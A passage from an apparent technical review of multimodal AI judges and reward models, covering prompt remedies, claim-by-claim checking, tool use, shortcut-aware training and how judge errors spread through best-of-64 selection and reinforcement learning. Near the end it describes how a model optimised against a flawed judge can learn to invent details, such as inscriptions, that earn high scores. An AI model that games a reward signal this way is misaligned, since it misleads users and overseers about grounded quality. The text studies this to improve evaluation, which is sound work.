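The reference should now include every detail from either candidate, confirmed or corrected. It would keep the sign's position and drop the invented park name.

The table gives each judge's accuracy on the *MLLM-as-a-Judge* pairs, in per cent.

| Judge | Plain | Caption first | Answer first | BIRCH |
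|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.5 | 65.8 | 65.1 | 75.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.6 | 68.0 | 69.2 | 73.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.9 | 66.9 | 68.3 | 73.4 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 65.3 | 66.7 | 63.2 | 75.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 8B | 65.4 | 65.7 | 66.2 | 71.2 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 59.2 | 59.1 | 59.1 | 63.1 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 59.0 | 58.9 | 58.0 | 61.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 56.2 | 54.7 | 53.3 | 59.5 |

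BIRCH also raised the scores of all eight judges on VL-RewardBench, by 2.6 to 5.8 points. The other two methods also give the judge an extra text to work from, so extra computation alone probably doesn't explain the gains. Always picking the more detailed answer would score 68%. Five of the judges in the table beat that score with BIRCH, and none of them did with plain judging.

BIRCH adds a moderate amount of computation: one more model call than plain judging, because the judge corrects and merges in a single pass. For LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 8B on one GPU, the time per item rose from 3.87 to 7.47 seconds.

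GPT-4o still picked the wrong answer in more than half of the misleading pairs, and its informativeness bias was still 44.8 points. Label errors may account for some of that. Zou and colleagues also describe two ways the method itself can fail. The detailed answer can influence the judge while it makes corrections, leaving a false claim in the reference. In other cases, the reference is accurate but the judge prefers the detailed wrong answer anyway. They don't say how often each happens, but a team can find out by saving the references and reading those behind wrong verdicts. If those references contain false claims, the judge needs better vision or a better correction prompt, but if they are accurate, the problem is in the comparison step.

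Zou and colleagues had GPT-5 score the references for correctness. Those written by Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 4.38 and those written by the weaker LLaVA-1.5-13B averaged 3.74, compared with 3.10 and 3.21 for the two original answers. The lower score for LLaVA's references fits the smaller gains for weaker judges. But GPT-5 is also an AI judge, so its scores are weaker evidence than a check by people would be.

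If the last digit on a receipt could be a 3 or an 8 and the judge "corrects" both candidates to 3, the reference will count against the honest answer that gives both readings. When the evidence is ambiguous, the correction prompt should therefore tell the judge to write down what it can't confirm, as it did with the aircraft, and to keep every reading the image allows.

### Adding one sentence to the prompt

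Cai and colleagues tried a much simpler method, adding a single sentence to the judging prompt. They tested five such sentences on ten of JUPE's judges, always with the explanation shown. The table gives average rejection rates in per cent.

| Added sentence | Persuasive argument: wrong answers | Right answers | Chain of thought: wrong answers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.4 | 11.3 | 24.1 | 9.8 |
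| Be conservative in accepting the answer | 30.4 | 14.3 | 30.8 | 13.7 |
| Determine your own answer first | 27.5 | 13.3 | 26.8 | 11.2 |
| The explanation may bias you | 25.3 | 11.7 | 24.3 | 10.9 |
| The explanation may be persuasive | 25.2 | 11.2 | 24.8 | 11.0 |
| Summarise the explanation first | 24.2 | 11.8 | 22.8 | 10.5 |
| No explanation shown, for comparison | 40.2 | 22.5 | 40.2 | 22.5 |

Asking the judge to be cautious worked best, but it recovered only 6 of the 16 points by which persuasive arguments had lowered the rejection rate for wrong answers. It also raised the rejection rate for right answers from 11.3% to 14.3%. Cai and colleagues report an improvement for right answers because they compare 14.3% with the 22.5% rejected when answers had no explanations. For a team that already shows its judge explanations, the relevant baseline is 11.3%, so asking for caution makes the judge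 reject more right answers.

The effect also varied widely between judges. The cautious prompt raised the share of wrong answers that Gemma 3 12B rejected from 25.8% to 48.5%. For InternVL3.5-8B, that share fell from 12.5% to 11.5%, while the share of right answers it rejected rose slightly.

Gemma also rejected more right answers, 24.8% instead of 9.8%, so its improvement is less impressive than it looks. Its discriminability (d′) is 0.64 both with and without the sentence, which means the judge became stricter but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Being stricter helps in JUPE because more than half of the answers there are wrong. In a set of 1,000 answers with only 100 wrong, the same rates would mean catching 23 more wrong answers but rejecting 135 more right ones.

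Telling the judge to determine its own answer first had a smaller average effect, but it led some judges to reject more wrong answers without rejecting many more right ones. Gemini 3 Flash rejected 37.4% of the wrong answers instead of 30.8%, while its rejection of right answers rose only from 5.2% to 5.4%. The instruction is weaker than the answer-first method that Zou and colleagues tested, because the judge can see the candidate answer and its explanation throughout. JUPE's main protocol also asks only for a label, so the judge may never have worked out its own answer.

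The average effect of summarising hides large effects in opposite directions. When wrong answers came with persuasive arguments, summarising roughly doubled Qwen3-VL-8B's rejection rate, from 15.7% to 31.1%, but cut Gemma 3 12B's from 25.8% to 15.8%. Nobody could have predicted this from the wording of the prompt, so a team has to test each prompt sentence on the judge it uses.

Asking a judge to reason step by step doesn't replace telling it what to check. When six open judges reasoned in writing before choosing a label, their average rating of wrong answers without explanations rose from 55.5 to 61.9 on a scale from 0 to 100. Their rating of right answers rose by about as much, so the reasoning apparently made them more lenient overall.

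### Checking one claim at a time

*MJ1* uses a more structured prompt that has the judge describe the images, list the claims in each answer, mark whether each claim is consistent with the description, assess both answers against the grading criteria, and only then give scores. The judge describes the images first, before its attention to them can fade.

*MJ1* is mainly about a trained judge, but it also tests the prompt on a Qwen3-VL model without that training, using 500 pairs for each of two tasks. Accuracy rose from 62.4% to 66.2% on edited images and from 53.4% to 55.1% on reasoning. The gain on reasoning amounts to eight or nine more correct verdicts, which could easily be chance, and 55.1% is close to guessing. When the researchers replaced the images with blank or unrelated ones, accuracy fell to near chance, so the verdicts under this prompt depend on the picture.

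The prompt shares a weakness with captioning, because the judge checks claims against a description it wrote earlier, and that description may not mention what a claim is about. It would be safer to send the judge back to the image for any claim the description doesn't cover.

Roy, Leiter and Eger (2026), in *VisExMEM*, check each claim against the image directly. Their method splits a caption into short claims, such as "there are two dogs", finds the relevant region of the image, and asks for a yes or no. A claim's score depends on how much more probable "yes" is than "no":

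claim score = σ(log-probability of "yes" − log-probability of "no")

overall score = average of the claim scores

where σ is the function that turned reward differences into probabilities earlier. The method writes its explanation only after it has fixed the scores, so a fluent explanation can't change them.

Roy and colleagues trained models for this, but they also tested models without that training, using one prompt to judge the whole caption and another to check it claim by claim. Across eight benchmarks of how well images and text match, checking claims raised the average score by 3.6 to 5.1 points, depending on the model. For Qwen3.5-4B, the average rose from 55.3 to 60.3, but more than half of that gain came from one benchmark, Winoground, where the score rose by 20.8 points. Winoground's paired captions use the same words in a different order, so an overall impression is of little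 use. On four of the other seven benchmarks, the score changed by less than two points, including one fall of 1.6. The average gain therefore overstates the improvement a team should expect on ordinary material.

Averaging the claims can also bring back the preference for detail. Suppose an answer to the park question correctly mentions a bench, some trees and a path, then invents a name. Three of its four claims are true, so a perfect checker gives it 0.75. Adding six more true details raises its score to 0.90, even though the name, the only thing the user asked for, is still wrong. A judge should therefore identify the claims that settle the question and fail the answer if any of them is false.

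Splitting an answer into claims does not remove the ambiguity in the evidence. In the benchmark that accompanies *VisExMEM*, seven people rated the same 30 image-text pairs. Their agreement, measured by weighted Cohen's kappa, was 0.60 on the overall ratings and 0.56 on the individual claims.

A checklist at least gives the judge an easy way to report that it can't tell. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), which scores generated images, gives the judge one question at a time and allows three answers: "yes", "no" and "irrelevant". The judge must answer "irrelevant" both when a question doesn't apply and when the image can't settle it, and both cases count as 0 in the default reward. A checklist for answers about blurred or incomplete evidence should give these two cases separate options, because only the unsettled questions are worth sending to a person.

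### Hiding the explanation until the judge has checked the answer

All five of JUPE's prompt remedies show the judge the explanation and instruct it not to be swayed. A natural alternative is to withhold the explanation until the judge has recorded a verdict based on the image, the question and the answer alone. The judge then reads the explanation, and may change its verdict only if it can name a visible detail it missed and confirm that detail in the image.

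The judge still needs to see the explanation eventually. JUPE's judges caught more wrong answers without explanations than with chains of thought, but they also rejected twice as many right ones. The second step is meant to recover some of those right answers, and the requirement to point to something in the image is meant to keep the explanation from simply lowering the judge's threshold for accepting an answer again.

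Nobody appears to have tested this staged design on judges. The closest experiment, by Lai and Huang, tests models that answer questions rather than judge answers. It uses 499 images of strange scenes, each paired with a false sentence describing what one would normally expect. In the staged methods, the model describes the image, and an arbiter combines that description with the sentence. Lai and Huang varied whether the model could read the sentence while writing its description. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

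| Model | Image and false text together | Staged, text visible during description | Staged, text hidden during description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 7.9 | 63.7 | 84.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.3 | 71.7 | 79.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.7 | 81.8 | 86.4 |
| Qwen3-VL Thinking | 41.7 | 75.6 | 80.0 |
| Qwen3-VL Instruct | 77.8 | 64.5 | 68.0 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 49.3 | 64.0 | 58.8 |

Hiding the text helped five of the six models, but only GPT-5.1 gained more than ten points. For most of the models, working in two stages mattered more than hiding the text. The result also depended on the source of the false text. When GPT-4o rewrote it for 100 of the images, three of the four retested models did 4 to 16 points better with everything in view than with the staged method.

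The experiment supports the design only loosely, because its false text was a caption rather than an argument for an answer under review, and its arbiter worked from the description without seeing the image. A judge built that way would again miss details that the description left out, so it should have the image at both stages.

A team could test this directly with little effort by having the judge grade the same answers under three conditions, with the explanation always visible, never visible, or visible only after the judge has recorded a verdict. The third condition is worthwhile if it catches nearly as many wrong answers as the second while rejecting fewer right ones. It also requires separating the answer cleanly from the explanation, which is often hard to do with ordinary chatbot replies.

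### Judges that zoom, crop and run tools

The remedies so far make the judge use what it can already see. But if a detail is too small to read in the full image, the judge needs a closer look. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of judges that use tools, divides their tools into those that collect evidence, such as cropping and document search, and those that verify correctness.

Ding, Fang and colleagues (2025) built *ARM-Thinker*, a judge that decides when to crop an image or fetch a page from a long document. According to Papernotes' summary of the paper, the 7-billion-parameter model gained 16.2% on average on tests of reward models. That gain reflects both the tools and the training the model received to use them. *VR-Thinker*, another tool-using judge, also requires training. It targets the shortage of frames in video judging by fetching visual evidence as it reasons, rather than having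 to take everything in at the start.

*VIABLE* (2026) offers a better estimate of how much tools help a judge without extra training. The benchmark tests whether judges can diagnose failures planted in AI assistance to visually impaired people. Its agent gives an ordinary model visual tools and a fixed sequence of checks. The agent raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on items with one planted failure by 3.2 to 6.4 points across three sets of material, and GPT-5.4 improved as well.

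The fixed sequence contributed more than the tools did. Removing the tools lowered average accuracy from 29.8% to 25.9%, while removing the sequence lowered it to 21.1%. The agent is also much slower than the plain judge, taking 64 to 124 seconds per item instead of about 13.5, mostly because of the visual tools. Even with the extra time, the full version misdiagnosed about 70% of the failures in this test, so it is still not a reliable judge.

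Tools can also introduce errors. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) tested eleven models on questions about scientific images, with and without tools. All eleven did better with tools, but the gains varied widely. Qwen3.8 Flash rose from 36.6% to 45.5%, while Gemini 4 Argon rose only from 54.9% to 56.1%. The researchers attributed 708 corrected answers to the tools, but also 250 answers that changed from right to wrong. These models were answering questions, not judging answers, but tools could also make a judge change a correct verdict to a wrong one.

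Some of those losses probably come from careless tool use. *FaithEyes* (2026) describes models that crop an image but miss the part the question is about. *Act Wisely* (2026) reports that many open models call tools whenever tools are available, even when the models could have answered directly. A crop in the judge's record therefore doesn't prove that the judge checked anything, and a tester should check whether the crop contains the disputed detail.

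Zooming also can't recover information that the image never held. A text-recognition tool may return "8" for the unreadable digit on the receipt without indicating any uncertainty. The judge would then treat a guess as evidence, much as audio judges did with wrong emotion labels. The tool should return other possible readings or a confidence score, and the judge must be allowed to conclude that the digit is unreadable.

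### Matching the remedy to the failure

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Cost | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caption the image first | Judge pays little attention to the image | A caption per image | Accepts details that the caption doesn't cover |
| Answer the question first | Judge accepts an answer that contradicts its own reading | An extra answer per question | Rejects correct details that its own answer omits |
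| BIRCH | Preference for the more detailed wrong answer | One extra call, about twice the time | False claims that survive correction enter the reference |
| Instruction to be conservative | Threshold for acceptance is too low | One sentence | Rejects more right answers, and has no effect on some judges |
| Claim-by-claim checklist | One false claim hides in a good overall impression | A check for every claim | Averaging rewards true but irrelevant details |
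| Explanation hidden until the first verdict | A plausible explanation lowers the threshold | One extra call | Untested on judges, and may reject right answers that need explaining |
| Zooming, cropping and other tools | Details too small to read in the full image | Five to nine times as long in *VIABLE* | Irrelevant crops and tool errors can overturn correct verdicts |

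## Training a judge that cannot rely on the text alone

Prompts and tools work around a judge's existing preferences. Training can change those preferences, but it can also create bad ones, because a judge learns whatever predicts its labels. In many preference datasets, the wording of the answers predicts the label almost as well as the wording and the image together.

### What three preference datasets teach

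Li, Wen and colleagues trained separate reward models on three datasets labelled in different ways. VLFeedback uses GPT-4V's ratings, POVID uses inserted errors, and RLHF-V uses human corrections, with the corrected answer as the preferred one. They then repeated the training, the testing or both without the images. The table gives accuracy, in per cent, on held-out pairs from the same dataset.

| Images in training | Images in testing | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V | Average loss (points) |
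|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 87.1 | 100.0 | 87.0 | – |
| No | No | 85.4 | 99.5 | 85.5 | 1.2 |
| No | Yes | 86.2 | 99.8 | 84.0 | 1.4 |
| Yes | No | 82.5 | 98.8 | 84.3 | 2.8 |

A reward model that never received an image lost only 1.2 points on average. The bottom row is more worrying because those models received images throughout training and still barely needed them. They had evidently learned to judge mostly by the text.

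The cost appears when a model meets pairs from another dataset. The next table covers models that had images in both training and testing.

| Trained on | Tested on VLFeedback | Tested on POVID | Tested on RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1 | 89.5 | 69.0 |
| POVID | 60.0 | 100.0 | 47.8 |
| RLHF-V | 67.5 | 75.0 | 87.0 |

Accuracy averages 91.4% on the familiar dataset and 68.1% on the others. The model trained on POVID does worst because the errors inserted into that dataset add unrequested description, which the model can learn to reject without checking whether it is true. When the researchers slightly reworded the two answers in one POVID pair, neither the model trained with images nor the one trained without them preferred the right answer.

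Length may explain part of the result below 50%. The preferred answer is longer in only 31.5% of POVID pairs but in 67.8% of RLHF-V pairs, so a model that learned from POVID to prefer short answers would usually be wrong on RLHF-V. But length can't be the whole explanation, because when Li, Wen and colleagues balanced the lengths in each test set, the accuracy of the text-only models fell only slightly.

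More data of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. A model trained on 3,000 VLFeedback instructions averaged 78.8% on the other two datasets, and one trained on all 79,000 averaged 79.3%.

Some of the drop between datasets may come from GPT-4V and human correctors disagreeing about what makes an answer better, rather than from shortcuts. To isolate the effect of shortcuts, the researchers split each unfamiliar test set by whether a text-only model got the pair right. The models with images were on average 39.5 points less accurate on the pairs that the text-only model got wrong. Pairs with wrong labels would also end up in that group, so 39.5 points probably overestimates the effect of shortcuts, but wrong labels alone can't explain a gap that large.

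A recent experiment shows more directly that a shortcut can keep a model from learning to use images. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) studies models that answer questions about images, not judges. One model trained on images alone, and another trained on the same images with captions in the prompt that often gave away the answer. The model with captions earned almost the full reward for accuracy (0.97 to 0.99), and so did the model trained on images alone, so a developer watching the reward would have seen no sign of a problem. But in a later test with images and no captions, the score of the model trained with captions had risen by only 0.120, compared with 0.323 for the model trained on images alone.

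### Giving more weight to examples that the text can't explain

Cleaning every text pattern out of a dataset is impractical, because people may not notice most of them. Li, Wen and colleagues leave the data alone and change how much each example counts. They train a text-only twin alongside the reward model. The twin starts from the same weights and sees the same pairs without the images, so its loss on a pair shows how badly the wording alone predicts the label. Each example then gets

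weight = text-only loss / (text-only loss + multimodal loss)

where both losses are the usual −log P for preference pairs. The reward model minimises the average of weight × multimodal loss.

Suppose the text-only loss on a pair is 1.2 and the multimodal loss is 0.4. The twin gave the right answer only a 30% chance of being better, and the model with the image gave it 67%. The weight is

1.2 / (1.2 + 0.4) = 0.75

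In another pair, an inserted error gives the label away, and the text-only loss is 0.05. With the same multimodal loss of 0.4, the weight is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.4) = 0.11

The reward model has the same amount left to learn from both pairs, but the pair that requires the image now counts almost seven times as much.

The researchers also give the weight an approximate meaning. If ρ is the share of the uncertainty left by the text that the image removes, a fully trained pair of models would have

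weight ≈ 1 / (2 − ρ)

The weight is then 0.5 when the image adds nothing and 1 when it settles the question. A weight as low as 0.11 can occur only while the text-only twin has a lower loss than the model with the image. If both models learned a shortcut at the same speed, their losses would be equal and every pair with that shortcut would get a weight of 0.5. The method depends on the losses diverging during training, and the results suggest that they diverge enough.

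With the weighting, average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on familiar data fell from 91.4% to 90.2%. The weighting also improved the answers chosen in best-of-64 selection. Smaller models gained less on unfamiliar data, 6.4 points with 2 billion parameters and 6.8 with 4 billion. The twin adds to the compute needed for training, but the developer discards it afterwards, so scoring answers takes no more compute than before.

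This is good evidence that the gain carries over to errors produced in other ways, because the wrong answers in the three datasets come from different sources. But the choice of dataset matters at least as much as the weighting. Without weighting, the model trained on 3,000 VLFeedback instructions averaged 78.8% on the other two datasets, while the one trained on POVID's 16,000 averaged 53.9%.

### What the weighting does to wrong labels

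A text-only model can fail on a pair because the image is necessary or because the label is wrong, and the formula can't distinguish these cases. The table shows the calculation for four invented pairs. "Pull" is how strongly a pair pushes the two rewards towards the order its label gives. Without weighting, it is 1 minus the probability that the reward model gives to the labelled answer, and weighting multiplies this number by the pair's weight.

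| Pair | Text-only loss | Multimodal loss | Weight | Pull without weighting | Pull with weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right label, and the wording gives it away | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| Right label, but the wording suggests the opposite | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Wrong label, and the wording says nothing | 0.69 | 2.0 | 0.26 | 0.86 | 0.22 |
| Wrong label, and the wording suggests the right one | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.52 |

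In the third row, the weighting reduces the effect of the wrong label. The model with the image gives that label a low probability, which raises its loss and lowers the weight, so the pair affects training only a quarter as much as before. This works only once the model can read the evidence. Early in training, both losses are near 0.69, and the wrong label gets the same weight as any other.

The bottom row is the dangerous one because in a dataset like POVID, where the wording almost always reveals the right label, a reversed label looks exactly like an example where the shortcut fails. With weighting, a reversed label influences training about 14 times as much as an ordinary pair from the top row, compared with 2.6 times without it. A few hundred reversed labels could then seriously harm the judge's training.

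Teams using this method should therefore have people check the highest-weighted pairs before the final training run. These pairs have the most influence on the result, and there should be relatively few of them in a dataset full of shortcuts.

Pairs with ambiguous evidence also gain influence. If people split 6–4 over which answer is better, neither model can get its average loss on such pairs below about 0.67, so the weight stays near 0.5. That is more than four times the weight of a pair whose wording reveals the label, even though the ambiguous pair has no clear winner to learn. Recording such a pair as a tie is better. The usual loss does not handle ties, but the one that Chen, Huang and colleagues use for VL-MDR penalises the squared difference between two answers' scores when they are labelled equally good.

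### Training on answers that are wrong only about the image

The other approach is to build pairs that the text can't settle. In *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, Park, Choi and colleagues did this with about 3,000 questions, each with three answers, and called the result the Perceptually Perturbed Judgment Dataset. They made it in four steps:

1. Take the preferred answer from an existing preference dataset, and keep it only if it matches the known correct answer. Being preferred isn't enough, since both answers in a pair can be wrong.
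2. Have a strong model such as GPT-5 list three to six visual facts that matter to the question and that the question itself doesn't state.
3. Have the model change some of those facts in the answer while keeping its format, level of detail and reasoning.
4. Have it write another version with the visual facts changed and the reasoning broken as well.

The researchers discard any altered answer that still reaches the correct result. The three versions are the same kinds as in the earlier example of the dogs and cats, where the totals were five, six and seven animals.

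The judge scores all three answers, and its reward is higher the closer the resulting ranking is to the intended one. Park and colleagues describe the reward as 1 minus the normalised edit distance between the two rankings. In effect, the judge loses a third of the full reward for each pair of answers it puts in the wrong order.

| Judge's order, best first | Pairs in the wrong order | Reward |
|---|---|---|
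| Correct, visual error, both errors | 0 | 1 |
| Correct, both errors, visual error | 1 | 2/3 |
| Visual error, correct, both errors | 1 | 2/3 |
| Visual error, both errors, correct | 2 | 1/3 |
| Both errors, correct, visual error | 2 | 1/3 |
| Both errors, visual error, correct | 3 | 0 |

If the output doesn't follow the required format, the reward is 0 whatever the order.

A judge that ignored the image could still do well by ranking the answer with the bad reasoning last and guessing between the other two. It would get a reward of 1 half of the time and 2/3 the other half, for an average of 0.83. The reward alone seems to give the judge little reason to look at the image.

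The training method changes that. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has the judge write several verdicts on the same question, five in this case, and compares each reward with the others in the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose all five verdicts put the doubly wrong answer last. Three rank the correct answer first and earn a reward of 1, and two rank the answer with the visual error first and earn 2/3. The average reward is 0.87 and the standard deviation is 0.16, so the three better verdicts get an advantage of about +0.8 and the other two about −1.2. Training makes verdicts with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, within limits on how much each update can change the model.

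Once the judge reliably spots the broken reasoning, rewards within a group of five verdicts differ only by whether each verdict catches the visual error. Dividing by the standard deviation gives that small difference full weight. But if the judge always prefers the answer with the visual error, all five verdicts earn the same reward and the judge learns nothing from that question, so the method needs a judge that gets it right at least occasionally.

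As a side effect, the three-way order teaches the judge to score an answer with false visual facts higher if its reasoning is sound. That is sensible for partial credit, but a user who asked how many animals there are gets a wrong number either way. If the judge must accept or reject answers, its threshold has to be above the scores of answers with false visual facts.

### Fewer planted errors missed, but a small gain on human preferences

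Training reduced Flex-Judge-VL-7B's error rate from 23.5% to 14.3% when the judge had to choose between a correct answer and a copy of it with a visual error. Response anchoring fell from 14.1% of pairs to 7.6%, while perception failures fell less, from 9.4% to 6.7%. This fits the training, which mainly teaches the judge to use visual details it can already detect.

The test images were not in the training set, but the visual errors were planted in the same way, so both sets could contain text-only shortcuts. GPT-5 or a similar model rewrote the wrong answers, while another model wrote the correct ones, so the rewriting may have left a trace in the text, as it did in POVID. The strict format instructions make this less likely. A team that copies the recipe can check for shortcuts by training a copy of the judge on the finished dataset without the images and testing whether it beats chance.

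Human preferences test the judge on errors from a different source. On the *MLLM-as-a-Judge* pairs, excluding ties, its accuracy rose only from 62.3% to 64.5%. In a separate comparison, Park and colleagues trained the same judge on 10,000 examples of different kinds.

| Training data | Reward | Accuracy on human-labelled pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 62.3% |
| Ordinary preference pairs | One pair at a time | 64.1% |
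| Answers with planted errors | One pair at a time | 64.4% |
| Answers with planted errors | Order of all three answers | 64.8% |

Ordinary preference pairs produced 1.8 points of the 2.5-point gain. The planted errors and the ranking reward together added the other 0.7, which could be noise. The ranking reward helped more with putting whole batches of answers in order, the task it resembles.

The improvement on planted errors may still carry over to other visual errors. People prefer one answer to another for many reasons, and a visual error decides only some of the pairs. If the judge became 9 points better at catching visual errors in general, but only one pair in 13 was decided by such an error, its overall accuracy would rise by about the 0.7 points observed. The experiment can't distinguish this from a judge that learned only to recognise planted errors. Testing the judge on the misleading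 pairs, or on natural mistakes like those in JUPE, would be more informative.

On single-answer scores, the trained judge is still well behind GPT-4o, so the paper's other headline result needs correcting. The paper reports that the judge's average correlation with human scores rose from 0.404 to 0.466, which would put it above GPT-4o at 0.439. But GPT-4o's figure is the plain mean of its 14 published correlations, and the same mean for the judge rises from 0.30 to 0.35. The paper apparently computed the two averages differently.

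The results for a stronger starting model are somewhat better. Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking went from 66.3% to 69.1% on human-labelled pairs after the same training.

### What other trained judges learn to do

Most other trained judges also start from preference labels and add something to them, but few of the additions specifically reward checking the evidence. *Skywork-VL Reward* (2025) presents a model that outputs only a score. *R1-Reward* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a judge that reasons in writing, and rewards it when its reasoning and verdict agree. *FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge to give consistent verdicts when irrelevant features of the input change. VL-MDR learns separate preferences for different qualities of an answer.

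| Judge | What the training signal rewards | How a judge could earn it without checking the image |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-VL Reward | Scoring the preferred answer higher | Predict the label from the wording |
| R1-Reward | The right preference, and reasoning that agrees with the verdict | Repeat the answer's claims in the reasoning |
| VL-MDR | The right preference overall and on up to three qualities, such as object counting | Predict each preference from the wording |
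| FairJudge | The same verdict despite changes in order, length, style or judging format | Make the same mistake every time |
| Perception-Judge (trained by Park and colleagues) | The right order of answers with planted errors | Notice bad reasoning or traces of rewriting |
| Shortcut-aware weighting by Li, Wen and colleagues | The preferred answer, mainly where a text-only twin fails | Memorise the twin's failures |

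R1-Reward's reward for consistent reasoning would help with judges that describe an error and then ignore it in the score, but this behavior accounted for only a few of the missed errors in the FOCUS tests. In the park-bench case, a judge could write that the name appears on the bench, choose the answer containing that claim, and still be consistent.

FairJudge first trains a judge on examples of judgments that follow an explicit rubric, then trains it to prefer verdicts that don't depend on answer order, length or formatting. Finally, it uses GRPO to reward the judge for reaching compatible verdicts when it scores answers singly and when it compares them. The two formats agreed in 65.5% of cases after training, up from 60.6% for the original Qwen3-VL-8B. On ten sets of human-labelled answers about images, average accuracy rose from 67.2% to 69.5%, but it fell on three of the ten. Those results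 mainly show that the training did not harm the model's vision. Removing length as a cue takes away one text-only shortcut, but the POVID results show that many others can remain.

VL-MDR comes closer to identifying the relevant evidence. It uses the image and question to select the three most relevant of 21 qualities, which include object location, counting and comparison between objects. It then scores the answer on each of the three and combines the scores. For a question about the number of dogs, counting should get most of the weight, which makes it harder for fluent prose to compensate for a wrong number.

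Chen, Huang and colleagues compared versions of the model trained on the same 200,000 pairs. On VL-RewardBench, the version with a single score reached 64.6%, and the full model reached 70.8%. A version with 21 scores but no separate preference labels for them reached 68.7%, so about two thirds of the gain came without those labels. The labels may help the judge use the right evidence, but they can't guarantee it, because the text can also contain clues to which answer was preferred on counting.

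Their data filter risks discarding the misleading pairs that a new judge most needs to learn from. Three large models judged each of 414,200 pairs, and the researchers kept a pair only if all three agreed with one another and with the original label. This removed 22.4% of the pairs. Many of those pairs probably had wrong labels, so removing them is useful. But the filter also removes correctly labeled pairs that fool all three models, as it would if they all preferred the invented park name to the honest answer that people chose. A safer filter would send pairs to a person when the models agree with one another but not with a human label.

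Text-only data can still help. *BaseReward* (2025) reports that adding it improves multimodal reward models. The text is all the evidence in such data, so a judge can properly rely on it when learning to recognise faulty reasoning or bad advice. These skills also help on multimodal benchmarks, but they don't include comparing a claim with a picture. A benchmark gain from text-only data is therefore weak evidence that the judge checks answers against the image.

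### Testing on errors from a different source

In results from Zhang and colleagues, a reward model trained on 50,000 pairs from MM-RLHF, a preference dataset, scored 94.7% on that dataset's own benchmark but 51.2%, close to guessing, on VL-RewardBench. A high score on a benchmark that comes from the same dataset as the training pairs can therefore be misleading.

The same thing can happen when a team adds data to a good training set. Zhang and colleagues started with 470,000 pairs they had built to reduce bias, then added pairs from other sources with and without curation. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

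| Training data | Number of pairs | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | MM-RLHF-RewardBench | Mean of the three | All items together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial set | 470,000 | 79.1 | 79.3 | 84.7 | 81.0 | 79.4 |
| With uncurated additions | 942,000 | 77.9 | 74.2 | 92.9 | 81.7 | 75.5 |
| With curated additions | 929,000 | 83.5 | 79.3 | 89.4 | 84.1 | 80.5 |

Adding the uncurated pairs doubled the amount of data, lowered two benchmark scores and raised the third by 8.2 points. The third benchmark has only 170 items, so that rise amounts to 14 more correct verdicts. It still raised the mean of the three scores, which would have made the worse training set look slightly better.

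Of the methods here, shortcut-aware weighting has the strongest evidence of working on errors from a different source. Perception-Judge improves more on purely visual errors, but only where the test errors resemble the training errors. The two could be combined by using a text-only twin to reduce the weight of any planted error that the wording reveals.

Whichever method a team uses, it should keep one set of pairs entirely out of training, preferably natural mistakes by the models the judge will evaluate. *Same Reward, Different Skills* trained a second model with every image replaced by a plain gray one, then tested both models on real images, and a team can run the same control on its judge. The difference between the two judges' scores estimates how much of the gain came from learning to use images. If the judge trained on gray images does nearly as well on the held-out pairs, training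 with the real images has mostly taught the other judge to assess text.

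## Using the scores: training, reporting and sending cases to people

A judge that does well on held-out pairs still makes mistakes, and the harm they do depends on how a team uses the judge's scores. A rare mistake shifts the average in a report only slightly, but it can spread in selection and training, where the scores determine which answers are kept.

### How selection finds a judge's false acceptances

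Suppose a judge gives its top score to any answer that mentions an inscription, even an invented one, and a model invents an inscription in 2% of its answers. If the team takes one answer per question, 2% of the answers have the flaw. If the model writes 64 independent answers and the judge keeps the highest-scoring one, the invention wins whenever it appears at least once, which happens for

1 − 0.98⁶⁴ ≈ 73%

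of the questions. The weakness would barely lower the judge's benchmark accuracy, because few of the benchmark's pairs would contain an invented inscription.

Reinforcement learning repeats this search many times. Each update also makes high-scoring answers more common in the next batch, so the model can learn to invent inscriptions even when it writes only one answer.

Li, Wen and colleagues tested how well the reward models they had trained on three preference datasets could select answers. InternVL2-8B wrote 64 answers to each question, and the reward model picked one. They scored the chosen answers on MM-Vet, which tests a range of abilities such as recognition and reading text, LLaVA-Bench, which tests helpfulness, and MMHal-V, which tests for hallucination. Higher scores are better on all three.

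| Reward model used for selection | MM-Vet | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (one unselected answer) | 43.4 | 73.3 | 3.26 |
| VLFeedback, standard | 49.0 | 80.5 | 3.70 |
| VLFeedback, shortcut-aware | 50.2 | 84.7 | 3.74 |
| POVID, standard | 46.7 | 69.6 | 3.43 |
| POVID, shortcut-aware | 47.3 | 73.8 | 3.71 |
| RLHF-V, standard | 39.9 | 73.1 | 3.55 |
| RLHF-V, shortcut-aware | 44.5 | 79.6 | 3.61 |

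Using the standard RLHF-V model to choose among 64 answers lowered the MM-Vet score from 43.4 to 39.9, so a team would have done better to use the first answer. The standard POVID model had a similar effect on LLaVA-Bench. With shortcut-aware weighting, which gives more influence to training pairs that can't be explained by the text alone, no score fell below the baseline without selection.

These losses don't show that selection favoured answers that contradict the image, because the hallucination score rose with every reward model, including the two that did worst elsewhere. GPT-4o scored all three benchmarks and may share some preferences with the reward models. Shared preferences would inflate the gains, but they would not explain the falls as easily.

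### Does AI feedback make answers more fluent and less grounded?

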